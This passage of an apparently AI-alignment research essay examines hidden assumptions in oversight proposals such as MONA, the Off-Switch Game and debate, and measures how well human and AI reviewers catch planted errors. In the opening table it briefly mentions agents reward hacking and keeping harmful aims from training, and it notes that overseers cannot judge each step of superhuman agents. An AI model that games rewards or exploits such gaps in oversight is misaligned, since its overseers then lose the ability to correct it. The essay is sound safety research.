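| A learned overseer can replace an ideal one | Heath, in a small pilot | No hacking, but little useful work |
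| Earlier training has not left harmful aims | Farquhar and colleagues, only in the grid world | MONA removed a hack the agent already knew |
| An overseer can judge each step of a superhuman agent | Neither team | Unknown |
| No single step can do unacceptable harm | Neither team | Unknown |

MONA usefully reduces the difficulty for agents whose individual steps people can judge. For strongly superhuman agents, it moves most of the difficulty to the overseer and the choice of step size. Heath similarly concludes that the method deals with one failure but depends on the quality of oversight, which someone else must ensure. This case was easy to review because Farquhar and colleagues had already disclosed nearly everything the review found.

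### How long hidden assumptions last

Other assumptions went unnoticed for years. The dates of some well-known proposals and criticisms give a rough idea of the delay. For example, Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, a forerunner of MONA, and Ngo later argued that an agent with short-sighted training might still learn to plan ahead internally.

| Proposal | Assumption | Who published the problem | Delay in years |
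|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference (Armstrong, 2010) | Full compensation has no harmful side effects | Soares and colleagues, 2015 | 5 |
| Approval-directed agents (Christiano, 2014) | Short-sighted training produces short-sighted agents | Ngo, 2020 | 6 |
| The Off-Switch Game (2016) | The machine's prior and reward calculations contain no serious bug | Carey, 2017 | 1 |
| The Off-Switch Game (2016) | The human knows everything relevant that the machine knows | Garber and colleagues, 2024 | 8 |
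| The Off-Switch Game (2016) | The machine is certain to update its beliefs correctly | Neth, 2025 | 9 |
| Debate (2018) | An honest debater can locate the flaw in a false argument | Barnes and Christiano, 2020 | 2 |

The median delay across the six cases is five and a half years. The cases are not a random sample, and people may have noticed some of these problems before anyone published them. But the table can't include assumptions that nobody has found yet, so the typical delay is probably longer. Developers could train several generations of models in that time.

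### Errors planted on purpose

Reviewers in other fields miss many errors. In a 2008 experiment described in *Keep calm and carry on*, Schroter and colleagues inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three medical papers, then sent them to more than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a leading medical journal. The reviewers found an average of about three of the nine major errors. The papers reported randomised trials, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, so the reviewers were checking a familiar format with well-known rules.

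*Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* reports on another experiment, which is closer to the task of spotting relocation because reviewers had to notice that a conclusion didn't follow from the results. The manuscript was invented, and 68% of reviewers missed the problem.

Training reviewers has not helped much. *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?* mentions a self-teaching course that slightly improved error detection, but the benefit disappeared within six months. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four trials with 616 reviewers and found that training had no effect on review quality, although results varied widely between trials. These findings are a reason to doubt that giving reviewers five procedures will be enough.

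Adding reviewers may help more. If each has a 30% chance of finding a given error and they work independently, the chance that at least one of three finds it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Reviewers with similar training tend to miss the same errors, so the real figure will be lower.

Results for AI reviewers vary widely. In *FLAWS* (2025), a test with 713 errors that each undermined a paper's main claims, GPT-5 found 39.1% when allowed ten guesses per paper. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a system that found 27% of the logical errors in 115 papers, more than the rival systems tested. The system's working notes also listed some errors that it left out of its final review.

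In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best of 11 AI systems found 71, the worst found 30, and together they found 93. The seven that they all missed were omissions. For example, Litvak deleted one paper's statement that the researchers had reported every measure and exclusion, and no system pointed out that it was missing. A hidden assumption in an alignment proposal is also an omission, so these systems may do worse on such proposals than their overall scores suggest.

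### False alarms

The best system in Litvak's test found 71 errors but made 512 comments. Some of the other comments may have identified real faults in the original papers, but Litvak didn't check them, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI reviewers catch errors and how often they make false criticisms. They planted 357 subtle, clear or blatant errors in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning, and also had 12 AI systems review clean copies. The highest detection rates were 71% in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the comments on clean copies were clearly wrong. Their own system, Skepthical, made about three clearly false accusations across 15 astrophysics papers.

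The rate of false objections varied widely with the type of error. Across the leading systems, 30% of the mathematical objections to clean astrophysics papers were false, as were 67% of those to machine-learning papers. For general objections, such as inconsistencies between sections, the figure was only 3%. Zubeldia and colleagues planted only errors with a definite location and a clear right answer, and did not test whether a reviewer can tell when an assumption is unreasonable.

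A reviewer looking for relocated difficulty can raise false alarms, because every proposal has assumptions and any of them can be called a relocation. A reader of Christiano's account of his method pointed out that one failure story seems to fit every proposal: the designers failed to consider some circumstance, the system learned a rule that fails there, and the circumstance then arose. Christiano answered that he starts from stories like this but adds details until they become convincing or contradictory. He agreed that deciding when to stop adding details takes discretion.

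A high detection rate means little if the reviewer also flags many sound proposals. Suppose 20 of 100 proposals relocate the difficulty, and a reviewer flags 16 of them along with 32 of the 80 sound ones. Only a third of the 48 flags are correct. The reviewer could reduce the false alarms by testing each objection on a reduction that everyone accepts. "It only moves the difficulty into arithmetic" is true of Goldwasser and Micali's cipher, so that objection isn't enough to reject a proposal. The reviewer also has to explain why the new location is no better than the old one.

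How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how much harm they do compared with missed faults. When researchers are choosing what to explore, a false alarm may end a promising line of work, while a missed fault wastes some of their time. A missed fault can be much worse than an unnecessary delay when a company is about to rely on a method to control a powerful system.

### An experiment to measure both rates

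None of these studies used alignment proposals, but researchers could adapt their design. They would write perhaps 40 short proposals whose essential components are clearly easier to get right than the original problem, for instance because engineers have already built them. They would make a second version of each, with one component changed so that it is about as hard as the original problem. Some of these versions would state the new assumption openly, some would hide it in a definition, and others would leave it unstated.

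Each reviewer would see only one version of any proposal. Half of the reviewers would use the five procedures, and the rest would have the same amount of time but no instructions. All of them would have to name the component they objected to, so that a vague suspicion didn't count as a success. The two measures would be:

- detection rate = altered proposals in which the reviewer names the planted component ÷ altered proposals reviewed
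- false-alarm rate = sound proposals that the reviewer accuses of relocation ÷ sound proposals reviewed

Suppose the procedures raised detection from 50% to 70% but also raised false alarms from 20% to 45%. With equal numbers of sound and altered proposals, the share of accusations that were correct would fall from 71% to 61%. The procedures would have made reviewers more suspicious, but no better at telling sound proposals from altered ones. With 100 reviews of altered proposals in each group, the 20-point gain in detection would be nearly three times its standard error. But reviews of the same proposal are likely to succeed or fail together, so the researchers would need many proposals as well as many reviewers.

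The hardest part would be deciding which components are as hard as the original problem. In mathematics, the researchers could plant faults they can prove, such as the loophole in ARC's first statement of its principle, which let an explanation contain the answer. For human values, they would need a panel to judge each case beforehand and would have to drop any case on which the panel disagreed. The proposals would also have to be new, since AI reviewers may have read the published criticisms of old ones.

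Litvak warns that planted errors may not resemble naturally occurring ones. To check this, the researchers could also ask reviewers to assess newly published proposals, record and date their objections, and see which objections other people confirm over the following years.
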